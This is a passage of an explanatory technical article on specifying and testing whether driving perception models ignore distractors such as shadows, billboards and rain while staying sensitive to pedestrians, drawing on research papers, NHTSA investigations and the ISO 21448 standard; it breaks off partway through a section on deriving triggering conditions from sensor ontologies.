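# Verifying that perception models in automated driving ignore irrelevant distractors

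## What a driving perception encoder does and what it should ignore

An automated vehicle senses the road with cameras and, in many designs, with radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). A perception encoder is the part of a learned model that turns this sensor data into internal features, which later parts of the driving system use to find objects and choose a path. The features it outputs for a given input are its representation of that input. The representation should change with whatever matters for driving, such as where other road users are, how fast they move, and where the lanes run. It should stay the same when a billboard gets a new poster or trees cast shadows on the road. A developer needs evidence of both properties before releasing the vehicle. Evidence that the encoder ignores distractors is harder to get, because a model can rely on billboards or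 shadows and still do well in ordinary tests.

A distractor is a variation in the input that should change neither the correct perception output nor the correct driving action in a given situation. The definition depends on the situation because almost nothing on a road is always irrelevant. In *Task-Induced Representation Learning*, Yamada, Pertsch and colleagues (2022) split the state of an environment into a task-relevant part and a nuisance part, separately for each task. In their driving simulator experiments, they counted the position and velocity of other cars as relevant, and trees, shadows and the colour and make of cars as irrelevant. That list suits their simulated drives, but on a public road a tree matters once it has fallen across the lane, paintwork matters when it marks an ambulance, and a shadow emerging from behind a parked van may be the first sign of a child.

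### From camera frame to steering and brakes

A camera frame might show a cyclist ahead in the vehicle's lane and tree shadows across the road. In a modular system, the encoder converts the pixels into a coarser grid with a long list of numbers at each position. A smaller network, the detection head, uses this grid to produce a list of objects, each with a class, a three-dimensional box and a confidence value. Other modules estimate the cyclist's speed from successive frames and predict the cyclist's position a few seconds ahead. A planner then chooses a trajectory that keeps the vehicle at a distance from the cyclist, and a controller converts the trajectory into steering and braking. If the encoder and detection head misclassify a shadow as an obstacle, an engineer can find the false entry in the object list.

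Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, began with many specialised models, including separate ones for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and recognising when a light turned green. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), these became impossible to maintain at scale, and the company moved to fewer, larger models.

An end-to-end system goes from sensor data to a driving plan in one trained model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, write the computation as

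T = f(Φ(I), s)

where I is the set of camera images, Φ the encoder, s additional input such as the vehicle's own speed, f the planning head and T the planned trajectory, a series of points that the vehicle should pass through. For the frame with the cyclist, the head reads the features and outputs these points directly. A controller follows them, though some end-to-end models output steering commands themselves. Nothing in the formula requires an object list. A shadow that disturbs Φ(I) may therefore show up only as a kink or a slowdown in T, with no entry anywhere that reads "obstacle". Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such systems.

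Real designs combine explicit objects with learned features. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs both. A decoder uses them to generate trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory before the vehicle follows it. Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end model is too opaque to trust at scale. As Axios points out, the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the mixed design gives testers more outputs to inspect.

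The tester checks for invariance, meaning that an output stays the same when the input changes in a specified way. Let g be such a change, such as adding a shadow to the image. The encoder is invariant to g if Φ(g(I)) = Φ(I). The plan is invariant to g if f(Φ(g(I)), s) = f(Φ(I), s). The first equation implies the second, but the second can hold without the first because the planning head may not use the features that changed.

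A tester can score the plan with an open-loop or a closed-loop test. An open-loop test compares the model's output with recorded data, such as the path a human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the output steers a real or simulated vehicle and so affects the next input. Waymo likens open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the vehicle.

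### What rain does

Engineers often speak of "weather robustness" as if it were one property. Rain shows why it is several.

Rain darkens asphalt, makes it reflect headlights, and fades colours. The cyclist is still there and the lane still bends the same way, so an object detector should give the same output as on a dry day. When it doesn't, the usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Rainy recordings often come from different streets as well, so a developer cannot tell from a poor score whether the rain or the road layout caused it. Wang and colleagues separated the two by using an image-generating model to repaint recorded frames in ten styles, including heavy rain and heavy snow, while keeping the road geometry almost unchanged. They then tested three end-to-end planners on five styles that they had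 kept out of training. A composite driving score, which includes collisions, lane keeping and progress, fell by between 5.8% and 10.1%. These figures are averages over several styles, so they don't isolate the effect of rain. When the researchers swapped in a general-purpose image encoder with fixed weights and trained the rest of the planner on top of it, the drop shrank to 1% or less, which suggests that the original encoders caused most of the fragility.

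Rain also hides things. Spray from a lorry can cover a cyclist completely, and a drop on the lens can blot out a pedestrian at the kerb. This is degradation, a condition that removes needed information from the sensor data, and training the encoder cannot recover that information. If a scene with a pedestrian and a scene without one produce identical sensor data, the encoder passes the same representation to every later module, and the system is wrong in at least one of the two cases. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". A sensor that still receives a signal, such as radar in heavy rain, can help, as can slowing the vehicle when its view becomes poor. Invariance would be harmful here, because if the encoder gave the same "clear road" features for dense spray as for an empty road, the planner would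 receive no indication that the view was blocked.

The distance a vehicle needs to brake from speed v is roughly v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With illustrative μ values of 0.7 for dry asphalt and 0.4 for wet, a car at 72 km/h needs about 29 metres to stop in the dry and 51 in the wet, excluding reaction time. The planner therefore needs information about wetness to set the distance behind a cyclist. One source of that information is the dark, shiny asphalt that the object detector should ignore when locating the same cyclist. An encoder that serves both purposes must represent the wetness without letting it disturb the detections.

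"Ignore the weather" is therefore the wrong requirement for the whole vehicle, and a recall by Waymo illustrates the danger. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reports that on 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo vehicle drove at reduced speed into an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes the defect: on faster roads, the vehicle may slow but not stop after detecting a lane that may be too flooded to cross. On that description, the vehicle detected the water but responded too weakly. The recall affects up to 3,791 units (NHTSA, 2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather-related limits on where and when the vehicles operate. This narrowed the operational design domain (ODD),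 the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a developer intends the system to operate.

### Missed objects and false alarms

A perception system can miss a real object or react to something harmless, and distractors can cause both errors. A model may mistake a shadow for an obstacle or overlook a pedestrian in front of an unusual background.

There is a trade-off between missing real objects and responding to distractors. A detection head assigns a confidence value to each candidate object, and the developer sets the threshold above which the vehicle responds. Lowering the threshold catches more half-hidden pedestrians but also lets through more shadows, and raising it does the reverse. A developer who counts only missed objects can improve the score by making the vehicle brake at almost anything, so a test for distractors has to count both errors. A better encoder eases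 the trade-off by giving real objects and shadows more distinct features, which changing the threshold cannot do.

The best-documented complaints about the second error concern Tesla. In February 2022 NHTSA (2022) opened investigation PE22002 after 354 complaints that 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars braked unexpectedly at highway speed with driver assistance switched on, which drivers called "phantom braking". Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the roadway. By the end of the investigation, NHTSA had counted 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars, most of them from Tesla's own records, and had identified no collisions.

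NHTSA (2026) closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring action from Tesla. It considered the demonstrated hazard low because the cars stayed in their lanes, drivers typically overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to lead to a collision. Reports had also fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026, after Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to address the problem. The agency added that closing the case does not rule out a safety-related defect.

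This is limited evidence about shadows. The link rests on drivers' memories of the scene, and sunny highways with shadows are common, so many uneventful drives would fit the same description. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. That is consistent with the camera model reacting to harmless features that radar would have helped to rule out, but the agency did not establish that shadows were the cause. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle is broken, covers how to find such causes systematically. A separate NHTSA investigation of Tesla's system in reduced visibility concerns the opposite error, failing to respond to a real hazard.

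### Why ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem

Machine-learning researchers call the underlying phenomenon shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned position rather than shape.

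The test failed to expose this because developers usually split their recordings at random into a training set and a test set, so features that occur together in one also occur together in the other. For example, if half the frames contain a cyclist, and a painted cycle lane is visible in 95% of those frames and 5% of the rest, a model that responds only to the paint is right 95% of the time in both training and testing. On streets where cyclists and cycle lanes occur independently, it is right half the time. If cyclists and cycle lanes always appeared together in the recordings, responding to the paint and responding to the cyclist would give the same answer on every frame, and no score computed from those frames could distinguish the two rules.

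More data of the same kind does not ensure that a model learns what to ignore. Waymo presents it as a strength of large models that data, rather than brittle human assumptions, determines what is relevant. Geirhos and colleagues hold that data alone rarely constrains a model enough, since even very large datasets contain systematic coincidences. Both can be right, because hand-written rules about relevance do break, and data can correct a false association only if it includes cases where the association fails.

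One shortcut is specific to driving and doesn't use the scene at all. A planner can predict much of a recorded drive from the vehicle's own motion, because a car that was braking a moment ago is probably still braking. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) calls this driving "by inertia" rather than by sight. Planners that use this shortcut do exceptionally well in open-loop evaluation, as *CausalVAD* (2026) notes, because the recorded human driver supplies a sensible speed at every step, whatever the model outputs.

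*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much individual objects influence SparseDrive, an existing end-to-end planner, on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The researchers deleted detected objects from the model's internal list one at a time and recorded how far the planned path moved. They used position, speed and time to collision to judge whether each object could physically have affected the vehicle. On average, relevant objects had 9.5 times the influence of irrelevant ones, but in individual frames the most influential irrelevant object shifted the plan as much as a real hazard did. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the standard open-loop measures by less than 0.1 metres, so a developer using only those measures would not have seen that the planner depended on irrelevant objects. The audit covers only objects that the planner detected, so it would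 miss a shadow that altered the model's features without being detected as an object.

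## Stating the robustness requirement

"The encoder ignores distractors" is not yet something a tester can check, because it leaves open which distractors count and what ignoring them means. A developer can make it testable by writing it in this form: for every scene x in the ODD and every change g in an allowed set G,

d(F(g(x)), F(x)) ≤ δ

Here F is the output under test, d measures the difference between two outputs, and the tolerance δ is the largest difference the developer accepts. Exact invariance of the encoder, Φ(g(x)) = Φ(x), is the special case where F = Φ and δ = 0.

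Some changes to the input should shift the output by a known amount, a property researchers call equivariance. If a pedestrian stands two metres further left, the reported position should shift by two metres while the class stays "pedestrian". *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) therefore builds a requirement from a formally defined transformation of the input, a range for its parameters, and a statement of whether each output should stay the same or move with the input. Adding image noise should leave every output of an object detector the same, so it should neither remove an object from its list of detected objects nor add one.

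One test of this requirement ran YOLOv4, an object detector, on a single street photograph with added random noise. According to an image-quality measure, people cannot see the noise up to a variance of 0.067. At a variance of only 0.001, the detector mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car that it had missed before. Finding the car was an improvement, but it also breaks the requirement, because the detection depended on invisible noise. A single photograph is enough to refute a requirement that covers every scene, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur. Proving such a requirement would take formal verification, since no number of passed tests is enough.

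### Which changes, and how strong

A formula can describe some changes, such as an increase in brightness. A change in a pedestrian's clothes or a shadow over part of an object is much harder to describe with a formula, and Hu and colleagues left both as open problems. For changes like these, the developer can define G by example, using pairs of images that differ only in the intended way. The requirement then covers those pairs and any other cases the developer can argue they represent.

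Named conditions also need measurable definitions. In a prototype for pedestrian perception, Hüger (*Do Not Forget the Obvious*, 2026) replaced "night" with the image's average brightness and share of dark pixels, "glare" with the share of bright pixels and high contrast, and "small or distant pedestrian" with the height or area of the box around the person. Anyone with the recordings can compute these values, but they only approximate the named conditions. For example, a black lorry that fills the frame at noon also produces a dark image.

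Real conditions often occur together. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a scenario with several extreme conditions at once, in which a group of models disagreed about a stop sign during most of the approach. A requirement limited to one change at a time would not cover this case. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since four kinds of change at five strengths each give 20 single tests but 625 combinations. The developer has to choose the combinations that are plausible in the ODD and record which ones the requirement leaves out.

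For weather, the natural measure of strength is a physical quantity, such as millimetres of rain per hour. Test facilities can produce a wide range of rain rates, and *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) gives a maximum of about 104 mm/h for the CARISSMA rain system. What the camera receives depends on drops on the lens as well as the rain rate. The allowed set should end where rain stops being a distractor and becomes degradation.

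### Which output, and how far it may move

The requirement can be placed directly on the encoder's features, but feature values have no natural unit. If an engineer multiplies every feature by ten and divides the next layer's weights on them by ten, the system behaves the same, although every distance between features is ten times larger. A tolerance on features is therefore meaningful only relative to something else, such as how far the features move when a pedestrian appears. Limiting how far features move can also be too strict, since the planner needs the encoder to represent a wet road. Bisimulation, which compares scenes by what would follow from the same actions, is one formal way to decide which feature differences matter.

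Detections have units, such as metres, that an engineer can relate to a hazard. If a pedestrian stands half a metre outside the lane, a sideways error of more than half a metre can make them appear to be in the vehicle's path or hide that they have entered it. At 40 metres, a half-metre error is an angle of only 0.7 degrees.

The developer must also decide whether the requirement applies to single frames or to the object list after tracking over time. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), which introduced a set of street images with labelled pedestrians, notes that many false detections do not persist as the camera moves, and cites a reduction of up to 37% from tracking. A system can therefore fail a single-frame requirement and still give its planner a correct object list.

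The planned path is the output most directly tied to safe driving, and in an end-to-end system it may be the only output available. But it can hide perception errors. If the detector mistakes a shadow for an obstacle in the next lane, the path stays the same until the vehicle needs to change lanes. The correct plan also changes in rain.

An average over all objects can hide failures on the ones that matter most. In a rainy example from *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the detector found a nearby vehicle but missed the pedestrians and buses around it. A single image doesn't establish a failure rate, but it shows how a detector could achieve high overall accuracy by detecting only cars. The developer therefore needs separate tolerances for each object class and distance range.

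### Human vision as the yardstick

The limit on strength should not be arbitrary. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) derive it from human vision in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They argue that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the model's, and they turn this into two classes of requirement.

Correctness preservation requires the model's accuracy on changed images to be at least as high as on the originals, for all changes up to a strength t_c, the point at which human accuracy drops. Prediction preservation compares the model's answers on changed images with its answers on the originals, so it needs no labels. It covers changes up to a strength t_p, at which people start to change their answers. Even tiny changes flip some of the model's answers, so the target is the level of agreement the model reaches on the least-changed 5%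 of image pairs.

Both classes concern averages over many images, which makes them weaker than the "every scene" form. In the paper's small example, ResNet50, an image classifier, recognised one of three cars in the original pictures and one third of the cars in brightened and darkened versions, so it met the correctness requirement. It failed the prediction requirement because it kept five of its six original answers, against a target of three out of three. A model that is wrong two thirds of the time can therefore meet the correctness requirement, which limits the loss of accuracy but sets no minimum level.

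To compare different kinds of change, the researchers needed one scale for strength. A setting such as "brightness plus 30%" will not do, because it improves a dark picture and spoils a bright one. They define the visual change between an original x and its altered version x′ as

Δᵥ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

where VIF, visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. They set Δᵥ to zero if a separate measure finds the change invisible, or if VIF indicates that the picture has improved. A value near one means that almost nothing survives by this measure.

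The threshold came from an experiment with about 2,000 people. Each saw pictures for 200 milliseconds and had to choose between "car" and "not a car". The researchers applied eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each, and collected five answers per picture. They sorted the pairs by Δᵥ, smoothed the results, and used a statistical test to find where people did significantly worse than on the originals. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this gave the following limits:

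| Change | Limit for correctness, t_c | Limit for predictions, t_p |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The researchers then tested 13 existing classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The models lost about half a percentage point of accuracy or less on ImageNet, but up to eight points on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures.

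No model passed, partly because of real losses in accuracy and partly because the pass rule allows no tolerance. A model passes if its average loss plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less. ResNet50 failed under Gaussian noise because its average loss was 0.0045 and its standard deviation 0.0061, for a total of about 0.0145. But a model that was exactly as accurate on noisy pictures as on clean ones would also fail at least 19 times out of 20, because random variation alone would keep the total above zero. With a tolerance of 1.5 percentage points, ResNet50 would have passed this test.

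Comparing the two classes is more informative. Under JPEG compression, one CIFAR-10 model ranked second of seven for preserving accuracy but last for preserving its own predictions. Its gains on some images offset its errors on others, which accuracy alone would not have shown. In a vehicle, the same instability could make a detected object appear and disappear between frames.

### Where human vision is a poor yardstick

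The human threshold is most useful for distinguishing distractors from degradation. If people recognise a pedestrian in a rainy picture, the pixels still contain the necessary information, so the camera is not the cause when a detector misses the pedestrian. However, a picture in which people cannot recognise the pedestrian may still contain information that a model can use.

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared models with people in a larger study, with 7,718 participants and 14 kinds of image change. No model matched human accuracy over the full range of change strengths, and the gap was largest for blur. But under heavy Gaussian noise, with Δᵥ above 0.85, the three best models were more accurate than people. A robustness requirement that stopped at the human limit would leave out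 noise levels that those models can handle.

Glare from a low sun also blinds human drivers, so a robustness requirement that stops applying where human performance drops would let the model fail in conditions where people are already at risk. The limit should be based on the distance at which the vehicle must detect a pedestrian to stop in time.

Lidar has hardly any human baseline, because people do not drive by looking at clouds of distance measurements. VIF measures the quality of pictures, and Shen and colleagues limit their method to changes in pixel values, excluding geometric changes. A developer could ask people to find pedestrians in a drawing of the lidar data, but the result would depend on how well the software had drawn it. A physical measure of strength is more direct, such as the number of laser returns that still reach the sensor from a pedestrian at a given distance.

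The thresholds in the table describe how people recognise cars in ordinary photographs. They do not cover rare objects such as an overturned trailer or a person in a wheelchair, and an average over common objects would hide a failure on either. The thresholds also do not carry over to other pictures, since the limit for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10. A developer would need to repeat the experiment with images from the vehicle's own cameras and for the objects that matter on its roads. The task would also have to change, because locating a car to within half a metre takes more information than deciding whether a picture contains one, and a driver watches the road for longer than 200 milliseconds.

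### Models that ignore too much

An invariance requirement is not enough on its own, because a model can satisfy it by ignoring relevant objects as well as distractors. A detector that always reports an empty road satisfies every invariance requirement, even with zero tolerance. A classifier that answered "not a car" to every picture would have passed the prediction-preservation test that all 13 real models failed.

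Trained networks show a milder form of the same fault. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found that they react to irrelevant changes and also fail to react to many relevant ones. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that training networks to resist small irrelevant changes can worsen their failure to react to relevant ones.

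*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) explains why no single limit on pixel change can separate harmless changes from those that matter. Robustness training usually treats all changes below some size ε as irrelevant and measures size by how far the pixel values move. But pixel distance does not match meaning, so some harmless changes to a picture are larger than the smallest change that alters its correct answer. Call the size of that smallest change ε*. If the developer sets ε at or below ε*, the model may still react to those larger harmless changes. If ε is above ε*, training teaches the model to ignore a change that matters.

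They demonstrated this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The model they used had a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that an output property holds for every input in a defined set. For 87% of the test pictures, the certificate guaranteed the correct original label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then altered digits within that limit until people read them as different digits. The model's labels matched people's on 60% of the pictures altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee was valid, but it covered alterations that should have changed the model's label.

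Digits are much simpler than road scenes, and the researchers chose them because no other vision task had models with comparable robustness. But the mismatch between pixel distance and meaning is easy to find on a road too. A pedestrian who is 100 pixels tall at 25 metres is about 25 pixels tall at 100 metres. At 10 pixels wide, the distant pedestrian covers about 250 pixels, or 0.012% of a full-HD frame, while a tree's shadow may cover a fifth of it. Any limit on the number of changed pixels that allows the shadow also allows the pedestrian to be removed. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always ranks changes correctly is as hard as solving the recognition task itself, because anyone who had one could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled example.

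The developer must therefore name the relevant changes. The most useful tests are hard pairs, two scenes that look alike but call for different responses, such as a pedestrian and a life-size poster of one. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* reports that detectors often mistake depictions and reflections for real pedestrians, and do so with high confidence even when the image is large. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a detector that mistook a person in a bus advertisement for a pedestrian, and a commercial driver-assistance camera that accepted a traffic sign shown out of context.

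A detector should recognise a stop sign in front of trees, houses or sky, so a developer may require its output to be invariant to the background. But the detector should also distinguish a real stop sign from one printed on a billboard, and it needs the background to do so. If the invariance requirement covers every change around the sign, a model can satisfy it only by giving both signs the same label. The developer therefore has to limit the requirement to backgrounds that do not change the sign's meaning, and also require different outputs for the real and printed signs.

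The correct output also depends on the component. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) used simulated scenes to test monitors that should flag unusual situations. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, described a billboard with a stop sign as normal and as not directly affecting the vehicle. The study counts this as a failure of the monitor, although the same output would be correct for a planner deciding whether to stop.

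Each invariance requirement thus needs a matching sensitivity requirement. For every scene x and every relevant change c in a stated set C,

d(F(c(x)), y) ≤ δ

where y is the correct output after the change. Requiring the output merely to differ would be too weak, because a detector could respond to a pedestrian's arrival by reporting a bus. The tester should also apply the distractor to both halves of each hard pair. For the pedestrian and the poster in rain, that means four cases: each of them, dry and wet. A detector that ignores the rain by ignoring people fails on the wet pedestrian, and one that reports anything person-shaped fails on the wet poster.

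### A worked example: detecting pedestrians in rain

The requirement below is an illustration. Its numbers do not come from a standard or a manufacturer.

| Element | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Scenes | Urban road in daylight, vehicle speed up to 50 km/h, one adult at the kerb or crossing, nothing blocking the view |
| Change | Steady rain from 0 to 20 mm/h, measured along the line of sight, with a wet road and working wipers |
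| Output | Object list after tracking |
| Range | Every distance from 40 m down to 5 m |
| Tolerance | Correct class; position within 0.5 m sideways and 2 m in distance of the surveyed position; no gap longer than 0.2 s |
| Pass rule | 299 independent approaches in rain and 299 in the dry, with no failure in either set |
| Matching sensitivity requirement | In the same rain, no pedestrian reported on an empty road or for a life-size poster; when a pedestrian steps 1 m towards the lane, the reported position follows to within 0.3 m inside half a second; 299 trials without failure for each case |

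The range is based on the stopping distance. At 50 km/h on a wet road, with the friction value of 0.4 used earlier, a car needs about 25 metres to brake. Half a second of delay adds seven metres, and the remaining eight are a margin. The tolerance is measured from the pedestrian's surveyed position, not from the detector's output in dry weather, because otherwise a detector that missed the pedestrian in both rain and dry weather would pass. This still limits how far rain can shift the detected position, since wet and dry detections that are both within 0.5 metres of the true position are within one metre of each other.

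The rule requires 299 successes because, if the true success rate were 99%, the chance of 299 in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. If all 299 tests succeed, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the success rate under the stated conditions is above 99%, provided that the tests are independent and represent those conditions. The tester must count approaches, not video frames, because the hundreds of frames from one approach show the same person under nearly the same conditions. One failure in a hundred approaches would still be far too many for a whole vehicle, so this rule can only be part of a release decision.

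Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, offer a related measure: the greatest distance at which detection quality exceeds a threshold with at least a chosen probability. They define quality as the detector's confidence multiplied by the overlap between its box and the true one. This measure suits comparisons between detectors, but a pass rule based on it must also require success over the whole approach, as the example does. Otherwise, a detector that met the threshold at 40 metres but failed at 20 would still be credited with a distance of 40 metres.

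Their track tests with a pedestrian dummy also suggest that 40 metres might be demanding. Averaged over many thresholds, the reliable distance of five general-purpose detectors was between 14 and 27 metres on a clear day. In rain by day, it fell to between 8 and 21 metres for four of them and rose from 27 to 35 metres for the fifth. In rain at night, all five did worse than on a clear day, with distances between 5 and 24 metres. The researchers had not adapted the detectors to the track or the camera, and they used a single dummy, so these figures can't be used to predict what a production system would achieve. The paper gives the rain rate as 64 mm/h in its main text but as 20 and 40 mm/h in its supplement, and the difference is large enough to affect whether a test falls within the requirement.

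Above 20 mm/h, the illustrative requirement no longer applies, and the vehicle has to detect that its view has become unreliable. If rain cut the dependable range to 20 metres, the vehicle could travel at no more than about 39 km/h under the same braking calculation, without any margin.

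## Finding the conditions that trigger perception failures

The pedestrian requirement covers rain because rain is an obvious concern. Developers also have to look for less obvious conditions, and ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) provides a common vocabulary for that search. The standard covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are gaps in a specification or limits of performance that can lead to a hazard even when nothing in the vehicle is broken.

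A separate series of standards, ISO 26262, covers hardware and software faults, such as a failed connector that turns the camera image black or a programming error that swaps two variables. It assumes that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as intended. If an intact camera faces the sun and the detector loses the car ahead, ISO 21448 applies. ISO concedes that such weaknesses could be called systematic faults, but they need different countermeasures. The examples of causes in ISO 21448 include a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, so the standard covers an encoder that reacts to shadows or billboards.

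### From trigger to harm

A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle and brakes. The circumstances that led to the error are the triggering condition, the classifier's poor accuracy is the functional insufficiency, and the needless braking is the hazardous behaviour. The braking causes harm only in some situations, such as when another car is close behind and its driver cannot stop in time.

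A failure requires both the trigger and the insufficiency. The same sign has no effect on a system that classifies it correctly, and a weak classifier causes no failure on a road without such signs. Triggering conditions are therefore specific to each system, so a developer cannot simply copy another company's list. A condition is only a potential triggering condition until someone has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour.

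Whether the insufficiency lies in the performance or in the specification affects the remedy. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, analysed the emergency brake of a test robot that detects obstacles with lidar. The robot brakes when an obstacle comes closer than

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b)

where v is its speed, ρ its response time, a the highest acceleration possible during that time and b the braking deceleration it can count on. With their values of 50 km/h, one second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s², d is about 40 metres. Heavy rain, which they set at more than 7.6 mm/h, reduces the grip of the wheels. If friction falls to the 0.4 used earlier for a wet road, b is at most 3.9 m/s² and the robot needs 47 metres. It could then hit an obstacle that its lidar had detected perfectly, because the specified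 distance assumed a dry road. A better encoder would not help. The remedy they propose is to detect the rain and lower b. Heavy snow that shortens the range of the lidar is a performance insufficiency, and for that they suggest adding radar.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) numbers the resulting areas as follows. The examples are illustrative.

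| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a dry road at noon, tested many times | Area 2: low sun on a wet road, after an analyst has identified the danger |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd billboard that nobody has tested and that has no effect | Area 3: flashing lights that hide a parked car, before anyone has noticed |

The developer tries to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. Finding a trigger moves its scenarios from area 3 to area 2, but the vehicle is no safer until the developer improves the system or restricts where it operates.

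Clause 7 of the standard covers this search. The developer identifies potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions in the planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, considers foreseeable misuse, and judges whether the system's response to each condition is acceptable. The results inform design changes and tests of the known scenarios. The superseded first version (ISO, 2019) used the term "triggering events", which still appears in older analyses.

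Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* that the standard offers a non-exhaustive list of scenario factors but no concrete way to find new triggers. Researchers have not settled on a method either. Patel and colleagues selected 51 papers on SOTIF from 1,014 search results, and they still list test case generation and the treatment of uncertainty in machine-learned perception as future work.

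### Low sun on a wet road

Suppose an automated car is driving at 72 km/h into a low sun on a wet motorway, and another car has stopped ahead at the end of a queue. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The wet surface reflects sunlight into the camera. Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) use the same reflection in *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* as an example of several conditions combining into one trigger. Each camera pixel can record values only up to a maximum, say 4,095. If the glare around the stopped car would need a value of 6,000 and the rear of the car 4,500, the camera records 4,095 for both. The outline of the car disappears, and no encoder can recover it from that frame. The triggering condition is low sun on a wet road, and the insufficiency it activates is the camera's limited brightness range.

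The detector now leaves the stopped car out of its object list. ISO calls a wrong result from a single component an output insufficiency, and whether it becomes hazardous depends on the rest of the vehicle. If the radar reports the car and the planner acts on it, the vehicle brakes in time. If the software discards radar returns from stationary objects, the planner receives data showing an empty lane. Neither weakness would have caused the failure alone, so ISO calls each a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

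Without glare, the system would detect the stopped car at 80 metres. With glare, it detects the car at 45 metres. The vehicle covers 10 metres in the half second before the brakes act, which leaves 35 metres, but stopping from 72 km/h takes 51 metres at a friction of 0.4. The speed at impact is

√(v² − 2μgd) = √(20² − 2 × 0.4 × 9.81 × 35) ≈ 11 m/s

or about 40 km/h. The late braking is the hazardous behaviour and the injuries from the collision are the harm.

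The car collides only when there is both glare and water on the road. With glare on a dry road, it detects the obstacle at 45 metres, needs 29 metres to brake, and stops with 6 metres to spare. On a wet road without glare, it stops with 19 metres to spare. In their first round of analysis, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues added only one triggering condition at a time to make causes easier to trace. A developer who stopped after such a round would pass this car under each condition and miss the collision.

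### Searching from the sensors outwards

Xing and colleagues derive triggers from how sensors work. Their method takes a description of the perception system and two ontologies, which are structured lists of concepts with their properties and relations. One ontology covers the surroundings, including objects that the vehicle must recognise, such as pedestrians; small things that it should ignore, such as leaves; and conditions that affect the whole scene, such as rain. The other covers the stages of perception, from receiving light or laser pulses to classifying and tracking a target.

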